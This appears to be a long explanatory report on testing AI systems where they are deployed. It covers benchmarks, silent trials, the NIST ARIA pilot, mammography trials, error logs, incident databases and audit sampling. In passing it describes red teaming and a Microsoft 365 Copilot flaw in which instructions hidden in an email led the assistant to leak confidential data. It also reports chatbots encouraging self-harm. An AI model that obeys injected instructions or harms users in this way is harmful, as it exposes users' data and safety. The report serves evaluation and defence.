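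That evidence suggests that benchmarks show the direction of progress better than the level of performance. METR's result illustrates why. If maintainers always accept half of the code that passes the tests, an agent whose pass rate rises from 40% to 80% goes from producing acceptable code 20% of the time to 40%. The benchmark overstates the level by a factor of two both times but still shows the doubling correctly. It does so only while the accepted share stays the same. That share could fall if developers train their models to pass tests at the expense of readable code, or rise if agents learn to respond to reviewers.

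Benchmark scores are least predictive of qualities that the benchmark doesn't grade. In the Princeton study, reliability improved little as accuracy rose. Of the three medical chatbots, Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions on its own but mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation. The differences in conversation were within the margin of error, however.

Benchmark gains are also a poor guide to how well a model will do any single job. In OpenAI's figures, results for monitoring training runs and writing serving code differ by 54 percentage points, more than twice the 23-point gain on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. A team that wants an agent to write serving code should plan around the 25% figure for that work, even if the models' average scores have doubled.

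## Testing a system where it will be used

Other organisations can measure a system on their own work, as OpenAI did. The quickest method takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet, and the slowest, a randomised trial, can take years. It makes sense to start with the quicker methods, because if any of them shows that a system isn't good enough, the rest are unnecessary.

| Step | What it can show | What it misses | Reason to give up there |
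|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the setting | Which errors and outcomes matter | How the system performs | Nobody can say what it should improve |
| Reweight existing results | Likely accuracy for the local mix of cases | Local differences within each kind of case | Even the top of the range is too low |
| Test a labelled local sample | Accuracy on local cases | Live data, timing and users | Accuracy is too low on cases the office can't route elsewhere |
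| Silent trial | Accuracy, timing and number of flags on live cases | What people do with the output | Staff couldn't handle the flags at any acceptable cut-off |
| Field test | How people use the output | What would have happened without it | Users ignore good output or accept bad output |
| Randomised trial or staged roll-out | The difference the system makes | Other places and later versions | An interim check finds harm |

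Few teams need every step. If errors are easy to spot and fix, as when a tool suggests titles for internal memos, a labelled sample and a short silent trial are probably enough. Field tests and trials are most worthwhile when people will act on output they can't easily check.

### Describing the setting

*Context specification* is a way to find out what people in a workplace need to know about a system before anyone picks a metric. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes it as a set of interviews, workshops and document reviews with the people who will choose the system, use it or be affected by it. The team turns each concern into a *construct*, a defined, observable property. For example, a manager who asks whether a tool saves time or creates rework is asking about productivity, which the team could measure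 by timing how long staff spend correcting the tool's output.

The result is a short document called a Context Brief. Holmes and colleagues write one for an imaginary rail operator whose software ranks job applicants and lets recruiters question a chatbot about them. The recruiters are short of time and have come to trust the top of the list. Holmes and colleagues therefore ask in the brief how often recruiters override the ranking, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application. Answering these questions requires observing the recruiters, however accurate the ranking is on test data.

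Suppose a second benefits office is thinking of buying the file checker from the earlier example. Its brief might fit on half a page:

- *Users:* caseworkers with about four minutes per file, and applicants, who never see the system.
- *Inputs:* scanned forms, 60% of them handwritten.
- *Decision:* whether to ask the applicant for papers before a caseworker opens the file.
- *Stakes:* a missed gap can delay someone's rent money by weeks, while a false flag costs a letter and some worry.
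- *Limits of use:* the system doesn't judge eligibility, and caseworkers check any file it can't read.

Holmes and colleagues haven't yet tried the method in a real deployment. They point out that it relies on process maps and incident logs, which many organisations keep badly. Still, a few days of interviews take little effort compared with testing the wrong thing.

The office then needs test cases that match the description. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, used a worksheet with six headings: use case, sector, users, intended outcomes, expected impacts and metrics. With it they interviewed 17 experts from the US financial sector, who named six uses, such as drafting credit memos. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 expand these into 107 test scenarios in three steps:

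1. Write a title and a one-sentence description.
2. Add the users, benefits, risks and metrics.
3. Write a full story and an objective for the testers.

People reviewed the output after each step, so bad ideas didn't become full scenarios. This kind of review is better at removing implausible scenarios than at noticing missing ones, which can be easy to overlook when reading 107 sensible ones. An office using this method should therefore add cases from its own complaints file.

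Choong and colleagues also found that the results of some uses are hard to score. For example, banks report suspicious transactions, but it is hard to link a report to any later police action. An organisation should find out at this stage whether it will ever learn the right answers, because the later steps depend on them.

### Reweighting existing results to the local mix

If the vendor breaks its results down by kind of case, a buyer can estimate local accuracy without running the system:

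local accuracy = Σ (local share of each kind of case × accuracy on that kind)

Suppose the file checker is right on 97% of typed files and 72% of handwritten ones. The vendor's test files were 80% typed, so its headline accuracy was 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 72% = 92%. At the second office only 40% of files are typed, so the estimated accuracy is 0.4 × 97% + 0.6 × 72% = 82%. The estimated error rate of the same software more than doubles, from 8% to 18%.

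The calculation assumes that accuracy within each kind of file stays the same. That would be wrong if the vendor's handwritten files were in neat block capitals and the office's are in hurried biro. It would also be wrong if incomplete files were harder or easier than complete ones, because half the vendor's files were incomplete and only 5% of the office's are. A finer breakdown deals with this second problem:

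| | Typed | Handwritten | Second office, 60% handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete files caught | 98% | 68% | 80% |
| Complete files left alone | 96% | 76% | 84% |

With 10,000 applications a month, the system would catch 400 of the 500 incomplete files and wrongly flag 1,520 complete ones. Overall accuracy would be 84%, close to the simpler estimate. But only 21% of the flags would be right, which is probably what the caseworkers would care about.

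The estimate is also less certain than the vendor's figure. If the vendor tested 400 typed and 100 handwritten files, the margin of error on its 92% is about 2.2 points. The office's 82% has a margin of 5.3 points, because it depends mostly on those 100 handwritten files. If a tenth of the office's files were phone photographs, which the vendor never tested, the system might get them all wrong or all right, so the estimate would range from 74% to 84% before any allowance for sampling error.

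An office that needs 90% accuracy can stop testing here, because even the top of the range, about 87%, is too low. An office that would accept 80% has a reason to continue.

### Testing a labelled local sample

The office now draws, say, 600 files at random from the past few months. Two caseworkers label each file without seeing the system's output, then settle any disagreements. The office compares their labels with the system's output. The office should keep the files from the vendor so that it can use them again to test later versions.

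Comparing the result with the reweighted estimate tests the assumption behind that estimate. Suppose the system gets 74% of the sample right, not the predicted 82%. It is right on 96% of typed files, as expected, but on only 59% of handwritten ones instead of 72%. The handwriting in the office's files is evidently harder for the system to read than the handwriting in the vendor's. The office could drop the system, or use it only for typed files and leave the others to caseworkers.

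In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's system for reading mammograms on images from 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016 by five services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The researchers followed the women's records for 39 months, so a cancer that everybody missed at screening still counted as a miss. Counting those cancers, the system found 54.1% of all cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%. The system cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the reader.

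That result is good, but it comes from old cases that someone had collected and tidied. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial, notes that a retrospective test can't establish whether the inputs will be available when the system needs them, or whether clinicians will use its output.

### Running a silent trial

In a *silent trial*, the system processes live cases but the people making the decisions don't see its output. Kelly and colleagues ran one in 2023 on 9,266 cases at 12 London screening sites belonging to two of the services.

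The system ranked the cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods. But the researchers had set the cut-off using the older images, and it made the system far too sensitive. The system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the cut-off. Over the next four weeks, the system flagged 6.7% and 10.0%, compared with 4.7% for the human reader at both services. At the second service, it was still flagging about twice as many women as the human reader.

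If the system had been live, the panels that settle disagreements between readers would have received many extra cases. There was a clue in the old data, where the system had flagged 10.9% of images from a newer model of one manufacturer's machine but 6.3% from its older model. Anyone reweighting results to a clinic's current equipment should look for differences like that.

The live connection also exposed problems unrelated to reading images. The national screening software couldn't record the AI's results automatically, and it required a reason for every recall, but the AI doesn't give reasons. However, the AI's reading was typically ready within 18 minutes of the scan, while the first human reading took about two days.

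Silent trials of other systems have also found lower accuracy than earlier tests:

- *From prediction to practice* covers a hospital model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Over 13 months and 5,882 appointments, its AUROC was 0.61, down from an already weak 0.65. The mix of appointments had changed, and staff were leaving the "reason" field blank less often, which mattered because that field was the model's most useful input.
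- *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes an AI agent that reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. On 884 notes in 2025 it did worse than on older ones. It matched human reviewers on the severity of the side effects in 62% of notes, and on their cause in 87%.

A silent trial hides the system's alerts from staff, so the alerts can't help make their own predictions come true, as live alerts from Epic's sepsis model could. Before the trial starts, the testers have to agree on what they will do if the hidden output points to a serious case that staff missed.

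The right length for a trial depends mainly on how common the condition is. The benefits office gets 500 incomplete files a month, enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within 3.5 percentage points. The London trial included only 73 cancers found at screening, so even a recall of 90% could have been estimated only to within 7 points. Kelly and colleagues didn't design that trial to measure recall. A trial should also cover any busy season, and if the testers change the cut-off partway through, they need fresh cases to check the new one.

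### Testing with real users: the ARIA pilot

In a field test, evaluators show people the system's output and record what they do with it. At the benefits office, a dozen caseworkers might use the system for two weeks while the office logs how long each file takes and how often the caseworkers reject a flag. This would catch the kind of failure that Bean, Payne and colleagues found with medical chatbots, which could produce the right answer but didn't convey it to the user.

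NIST has tried to build a general method for such tests. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications based on language models. The applications had to do one or more of three jobs:

- *TV Spoilers:* discuss a television series without giving away the plot.
- *Meal Planner:* suggest food that fits the user's diet and preferences.
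- *Pathfinder:* help plan a trip with correct facts.

These harmless tasks stand in for serious ones. According to the full report from NIST (2025), a plot twist represents private or dangerous information that a system should withhold, a diet represents the risks of personalised advice, and travel facts represent the danger of confident falsehoods. An application could break its rules by withholding too much as well as by releasing too much, so a chatbot that refused every question would also fail.

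#### Three levels of testing

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In *model testing*, an engineer ran a fixed script of three to eight prompts, such as a request for the cheapest way to travel to Baltimore with three friends. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application fail, for instance by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In *field testing*, people planned their own meals or trips, chatted for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire about whether the answers were helpful, accurate and complete.

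Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, told GovCIO Media & Research in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe how well complex AI systems perform. He said that red teaming and field testing can reveal effects nobody anticipated. ARIA, NIST's AI evaluation program, does not certify applications, so none passed or failed.

#### What the annotators could agree on

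Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations across five categories of question. The number of annotators and annotations varied by category. Four annotators made 964 annotations about risk, while two made the 62 about how the conversation went.

The annotators were first asked whether an application had broken its rules, and they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times, and that they couldn't tell 111 times. NIST also reports answers collected after what it calls calibration, which here means getting the annotators to apply the question consistently. That set had 49 yes answers, 218 no answers, and none undecided. Violations made up 29% of the definite answers in the first set and 18% in the second. The two sets may cover different dialogues, so the difference doesn't reliably show the effect of calibration. Anyone quoting a violation rate from the pilot should say which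 set it comes from.

The percentage of dialogues on which two annotators agree can also be misleading. If each answers "no" 82% of the time, they will agree on about 70% of dialogues by chance alone. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators would agree 70% of the time by chance, observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Two annotators can also agree and both be wrong, because they read transcripts afterwards and may not know whether a recipe suited the person who asked for it.

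#### The scoring tree

NIST combined all this evidence in a *measurement tree*, which Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain in detail. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. The tree then combines the numbers in stages:

1. It combines the answers to each question across conversations.
2. It combines the questions, separately for annotators and for users.
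3. It averages the annotators' and users' scores to get one score for each level of testing. Model testing has only annotators' scores.
4. It takes the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

For the meal planner in field tests, the annotators' score was 3.56 and the users' was 2.03, which average to 2.80.

| Risk score, 0 to 10 | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
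|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing (scripted) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest level) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Field testing, annotators only, on the five questions also used in model testing (calculated) | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

The scripted test made the travel planner look safer than it was in ordinary use, and made the meal planner look much riskier. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference in the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals.

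In the last row of the table, annotators who answered the same five questions about the meal planner's field conversations gave an average score of 2.84, still less than half of 6.30. Inattentive users can't explain that gap, because the annotators' average doesn't include the users' own scores. The script is a more likely explanation. One of its prompts begins "Actually, this is what I meant" and another is a complaint about missing cheese, and neither would make sense if the application received each prompt by itself. Greenberg and colleagues add that the high scores came from small samples.

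The meal planner's overall score, 6.30, is the highest of the three, so the doubtful script determines it too, and the planner's better results with real users don't affect it. Taking the maximum is cautious because it stops a good result from hiding a bad one, but it makes the score depend on whichever test was worst designed. Readers can at least use the tree to trace the score back to its source.

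The scores do not show that application A is better than application C. NIST warns that "comparisons across columns are not meaningful", because each column is a different application doing a different task. Avoiding spoilers may be harder than planning a trip. The scores also have no margins of error and came from a small group of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. The item on superfluous information looks suspect too. In field tests, annotators rated it at 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for three unrelated applications, which suggests that the item reflects their habits or the scale more than the applications.

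A field test like this has no control group, so it can't show whether people would have planned better meals with a cookbook. The test has served its purpose once the organisation knows how people use the system and has fixed the obvious problems.

### Measuring the difference a system makes

Randomised trials supply the missing comparison. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is a good model because its researchers tested the whole screening process, including the radiologists, and waited to see which cancers screening had missed in each group.

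*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) gives the trial's full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

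| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Counting them required a two-year wait, but without that count nobody would know how many cancers the radiologists had missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher.

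That still counts as a success, because the researchers set out to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse. They had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just below that. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% fall.

Recall was significantly higher with AI, but only about a third of the gain came from missing fewer cancers. The rest came from finding additional ones. The published rates imply that radiologists with AI found about 338 cancers at screening and missed 82, while those without it found 262 and missed 93. If the AI group had also missed 93, its recall would still have been 78%. Two random groups of equal size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group 355. Some of the extra cancers would presumably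 have surfaced later, and finding those early is a benefit, but others might never have caused harm. It is somewhat reassuring that recall was higher for invasive cancers but not for early, non-invasive ones, which are more often harmless.

The researchers checked for harm before the study ended. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. A clearly lower rate with AI would have been grounds to stop the study.

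In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Barcelona breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez praised the trial's size and design, and the 44% cut in reading work. But he said the results might not carry over because the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and recorded nothing about ethnicity. A clinic with junior staff and different machines would still need a local sample and a silent trial.

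#### A staged roll-out

An organisation that already plans to introduce a system can test it by giving it to different groups in random order. The benefits office might draw lots to decide which teams start in January and which in March, then compare how many of their claims stall in February, since that is what the system is supposed to change. It should randomise teams instead of files, because a caseworker who learns from the system's flags will apply the lesson to other files too.

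A trial can be short if the outcome it measures is common and occurs quickly. Suppose 30% of incomplete claims now stall for more than a month, and the office hopes to reduce that to 20%. A trial that randomised individual claims would need about 580 incomplete ones for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The office gets that many in five weeks and would know the outcomes a month later. Randomising by team would take longer, because claims handled by the same team tend to turn out alike.

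### Choosing the tests with NIST's draft method

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from NIST, sets out a method for planning such tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft in August 2026 and invited comments until 6 October. Under the draft, an organisation tests a system through *Events* and *Tools*, which produce data on *Blocks* related to whatever it wants to measure. For the benefits office, an Event might be a two-week silent trial, a Tool might be a script that compares flags with caseworkers' decisions, and a Block might be recall on handwritten files.

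Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the method's four stages:

1. *Articulate and organise:* state what the organisation wants to find out.
2. *Define and construct:* decide what to measure and build the tests.
3. *Apply and measure:* run them.
4. *Synthesise and interrogate:* work out what the results mean for the decision.

Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, likes that the draft contains no standard list of tests, because companies get very good at completing assessments without learning anything from them. The draft also warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people make it a target. Marks would ask of any evaluation what the testers wanted to learn, why they chose those measurements, which assumptions affected the results, and what they left untested.

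Because the method lets a vendor choose its own objectives and tests, the vendor can choose easy ones and still follow all four stages. The method is therefore more useful to an organisation testing a system for its own use than to a buyer reading a vendor's report, unless the buyer sets the objectives.

### When models change faster than trials

An obvious objection to field tests and trials is that they are slow and expensive, while developers release new models every few months. Greenberg and colleagues accept that studies with human subjects can need substantial investment in specialist staff and infrastructure. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its full results appeared almost five years later. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* points out that the trial used version 1.7 of the AI system, and the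 maker has since released version 2.1.

The same study of Norwegian mammograms suggests a way to connect an old trial to a new version. The researchers ran both versions on past images. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers the figure hardly changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. The update therefore seems no worse than the version in the trial, but these results give little reason to expect it to prevent more interval cancers. A comparison like this takes far less time than a new trial, though it doesn't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

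The benefits office can likewise retest the system on its 600 labelled files whenever the vendor updates it. If accuracy on each kind of file does not fall and the number of flags stays about the same, the results of the earlier field test probably still apply. The office should repeat the field test when something changes that affects the users, such as the screen layout, the way flags are explained or the group of staff using the system. Chatbots will need new field tests more often than file checkers, since an update can change the whole conversation.

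Organisations could also share the cost. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. FRAME plans to have large panels of people carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what they did, including when they gave up or worked around the system's answer. It also plans to run scripted chatbots through the same scenarios, so that evaluators can see how far real use differs from the ideal. A "metrics hub" would then publish regular figures on problems such as rework and over-reliance.

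Schwartz and Waters argue that shared infrastructure makes human testing faster and easier to repeat. That is plausible, because recruiting people and writing scenarios take much of the time, and a standing panel means doing both only once. But their paper proposes a plan and reports no trials, so it gives no evidence of how fast or cheap the tests will be. A panel of strangers working on stand-in tasks also can't reproduce the working conditions of a caseworker with four minutes per file, so the caseworker's office would still have to test the system with its own staff.

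## Recording errors and tracking accuracy after launch

Once a system is live, the benefits office needs a log of individual errors so that staff can correct them and find their causes. It also needs to measure regularly how often errors happen. Counting log entries, as organisations often do, doesn't work for this.

### What an entry in the error log holds

The event log shows only that the system flagged file 4,112. An error log entry starts when someone opens the file and finds nothing missing.

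| Field | Entry for file 4,112 |
|---|---|
| Input | The nine-page scan, exactly as the system received it |
| Output | "Incomplete: no payslip" |
| System version | Model 2.3, flagging cut-off 50%, scanner software 7.1 |
| Stated confidence | 81% |
| Found by | Caseworker, on opening the file |
| Harm | Needless letter and two phone calls; payment not delayed |
| Cause | Data: payslip scanned upside down |
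| Correction | Flag removed, applicant told, scanner set to rotate pages |

The office should save the original scan because the applicant may add papers later, and without the scan nobody could tell what the system had read. The version field should record everything that can change an output, including the cut-off and the scanner software.

Entries about AI agents need to be longer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends recording the exact model and system version, the settings that control randomness, and the tools the agent could use. Developers should also keep the full prompts, tool results and written reasoning in case an investigator needs them. The paper cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let attackers extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Microsoft fixed it, but the public advisories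 left out the details that would show why the assistant followed those instructions.

Full logs contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting the entry and keeping the complete record for a limited period, or longer if someone opens an investigation. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Thirty days would be too short for the office, where people may not notice a missed payslip until a claim stalls six weeks later.

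### Finding the cause

Staff can sort most errors with four checks, in this order:

1. Correct the input and run the file again. If the output is now right, the cause is *data*.
2. If the input was sound and the output was wrong, the cause is the *model*.
3. If the output was right but the screen or letter conveyed it badly, the cause is the *interface*.
4. If the output was right and clear but someone ignored it, or used it for a purpose it didn't suit, the cause is *use*.

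With a language model, staff should run the file several times, since one correct answer on a second attempt may be luck.

Many errors have more than one cause. When a model misreads an upside-down payslip, the scanner could have rotated the page, or the vendor could have trained the model to read upside-down pages. Ezell and colleagues use different categories (system, context, and flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts) and let them overlap, because the purpose of sorting is to find something to fix. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, adds organisational causes such as workload and poor training. These are easy to miss when reviewing entries one at a time. If most "use" errors happen on the busiest day of the week, for example, the cause is probably workload, which retraining the model won't fix.

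### Near-misses and complaints

A near-miss is an error that someone catches before it does harm, such as when a caseworker deletes a mistaken letter before it goes out. It belongs in the log, with "none" under harm, because the same fault may go uncaught next time. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which uses a hospital as its example, also suggests watching for clusters of overrides, IT tickets and unusual processing times.

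Someone has to check each case where a caseworker overrides the system, because an override doesn't prove that the system was wrong. The entry should stay in the log even if the caseworker was mistaken, since staff who keep overruling good output are also a problem.

Complaints reveal some errors far better than others. An applicant who gets a needless letter knows that something went wrong, but one whose missing payslip went unnoticed knows only that the money is late and may not know that software was involved. The office itself therefore has to trace stalled claims back to the system's output. Pop-up surveys are unlikely to reveal the errors that complaints miss, because most people ignore the surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

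### Why a count of errors is not an error rate

The number of entries in a log depends on three things:

logged errors = cases × error rate × share of errors that someone notices and logs

The system misses about 40 incomplete files a month. Suppose staff log 10 of those misses in March. In April a manager asks them to trace every stalled claim, and they log 30. The count has tripled, although the system is as accurate as before. If the office judged the manager by the count, the easiest way to lower it would be to stop tracing claims.

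Company figures have the same weakness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, points out that the number of accounts Anthropic bans partly reflects how much the company invests in detecting misuse.

#### Compliance data used as a ranking

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when people use such records to compare systems. Its example is California, which required companies testing driverless cars to report their mileage and each "disengagement", when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. The state's motor vehicle department says it did not design the reports to compare companies.

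Suppose two companies' cars are equally good, with one disengagement per 10,000 miles on highways and one per 1,000 miles in cities. If the first company does 90% of its testing on highways and the second does 90% in cities, they will report 1.9 and 9.1 disengagements per 10,000 miles, respectively, and a ranking would make the second company's cars look almost five times worse.

A more basic problem with US federal crash reports is that they come without data on miles driven. Some are unverified, and several can describe the same crash.

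Lin and colleagues name five mismatches between a record and the claim someone bases on it:

- *construct*: the event recorded isn't the quality claimed, as when disengagements stand in for safety
- *exposure*: nobody knows how many chances there were for the event to happen
- *domain*: the systems worked under different conditions
- *capture*: organisations noticed or defined events differently
- *governance*: whoever controls the data has an interest in the result.

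They propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators state the claim first and then specify the evidence required to support it on each of these points. They would still let operators analyse their own systems, because often only the operator has the exposure data, as Waymo does for its mileage. In return, the operator should disclose its definitions and methods and allow independent replication where possible.

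Nobody has tried out the contract yet, and the paper's only detailed case is driving. Much of the contract is ordinary good practice in measurement. Its most useful advice is to record exposure from the first day, because an organisation that doesn't may never be able to recover that data. For the benefits office, that means storing the number of files the system processed each week, by type, alongside the errors.

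### Public incident databases

Public incident databases record AI errors from across the field. The two best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which collects reports from volunteers, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses language models to sort news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the AIM, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

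The totals differ partly because of how the databases work. AIM groups articles within a four-day window, so a later report on the same event can appear as a new incident. The AIID has human editors, but just 123 named contributors sent in 84% of its submissions, so its coverage depends heavily on what a small group reads.

Both databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. A benefits system that wrongly delays a few claims in every town would probably never appear in either one.

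Mengesha and colleagues show how far a count can diverge from a rate. They examined how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations where US users sought support about suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
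| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful share (calculated) | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

The estimates suggest that each conversation with a chatbot became safer but total harm grew because use grew faster, whereas the entries suggest that chatbots became much more dangerous. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, the probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen was only 59%.

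Researchers have also used the databases to study how organisations respond to failures and whether companies disclose the relevant risks to investors. News stories are a poor source for some of this work. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes an entry in which the recorded response to an incident was an executive telling a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you."

Ezell and colleagues add that the databases lack the activity logs, system details and tool information needed to establish causes. Before launch, the office could still search them for failures of other benefits systems and add similar files to its tests.

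### Estimating the true rate with an audit

To measure the error rate, the office has to check a random sample of cases, whether or not anyone suspects an error. Caseworkers open every flagged file anyway, so they know that about 460 of the month's 1,220 flags are right, but they don't know how many of the 8,780 unflagged files are incomplete.

Suppose they check 200 of these at random and find no incomplete files. The true share could still be as high as 1.5%, because at that level a sample of 200 would contain no incomplete file about 5% of the time. In general, when a check of *n* cases finds nothing, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. Here that means up to about 130 missed files a month, so recall could be as low as 460 / (460 + 130) = 78%. The actual number of missed files in this example is 40, and the sample had a 40% chance of finding none of them.

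If the office checks 200 files every month, it will have checked 2,000 after ten months. If nine of those are incomplete, the office can estimate that the system misses between about 18 and 75 incomplete files a month and that its recall is between 86% and 96%, provided the system and the applications haven't changed much.

Auditors who know that the system cleared a file may read it less carefully. The office can avoid this by hiding the system's output and mixing some flagged files in with the cleared ones.

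### Checking more of the doubtful files

*Stratified sampling* divides the cases into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. The system's own score is an obvious way to form the groups. Suppose 780 of the month's unflagged files scored just below the cut-off and the other 8,000 scored far below it. Over ten months, auditors check 800 of the borderline files and find 33 incomplete, and check 1,200 of the clear ones and find 1. Each result has to be scaled to the size of its group:

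monthly misses = 780 × 33/800 + 8,000 × 1/1,200 = 32 + 7 = 39

Scaling up 34 incomplete files in 2,000 without accounting for the groups would give 149 misses, almost four times too many, because the auditors deliberately looked where errors were common.

If the system really misses 32 borderline files and 8 clear ones, the standard error of this estimate is about 9 files, compared with 13 for a simple random sample of the same size. The office would have to check about 4,200 files at random to get the same precision. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) reports larger efficiency gains, up to tenfold, on image data.

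Concentrating checks on doubtful cases can make accuracy estimates worse if the scores used to identify those cases are overconfident. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this approach on 19 question-answering systems, using automatic scores for whether each answer's source supported it. Compared with sampling each group in proportion to its size, the method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) for 13 systems, by up to 50%, and increased it for six, by up to 72%. In the worst case, the scores indicated near-certain support for one group of answers, so the method reduced the checks there from 25 to 5, but 23% of those answers were unsupported.

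Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional samples. This is sensible when errors are common, but proportional sampling would reduce the standard error for the office's rare misses only from 13.2 to 13.0. Checking extra borderline files is worth the risk here, as long as a large share of the checks, 60% in this example, still goes to files the system rates as clear.

### Combining human checks with an automatic judge

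*Prediction-powered inference*, described earlier as a way to correct an AI judge's scores, also gives a margin of error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023).

Suppose the office adds a chatbot that tells applicants which papers to send. An AI judge accepts 90% of 10,000 answers. Caseworkers and the judge both grade a separate random sample of 200. The caseworkers accept 170 (85%) and the judge accepts 178 (89%). The judge's acceptance rate is 4 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 86%.

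The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the caseworkers disagree. Suppose the judge accepts 12 answers that the caseworkers reject and rejects 4 that they accept. With *n* answers graded by both and *N* by the judge alone:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human) / *n* + variance of judge / *N*)

= 1.96 × √(0.0784 / 200 + 0.09 / 10,000) = 3.9 points

The caseworkers' grades alone would give 85% with a margin of 4.9 points. The judge has made 200 human checks worth about 320.

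A later version applies only part of the correction when the judge is less reliable. The best weight here is 0.74, so the estimate is 85% + 0.74 × (90% − 89%) = 85.7%, with a margin of 3.8 points.

An office choosing between automatic judges can estimate in advance how many human labels each would save. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and automatic scores when there are many more automatic scores than human ones. They derive this for comparisons between two systems, but the same formula applies to a single average. The chatbot's judge has a correlation of 0.66 with the caseworkers, so it saves about 43% of the labels, while a judge with a correlation of 0.3 would save 9%.

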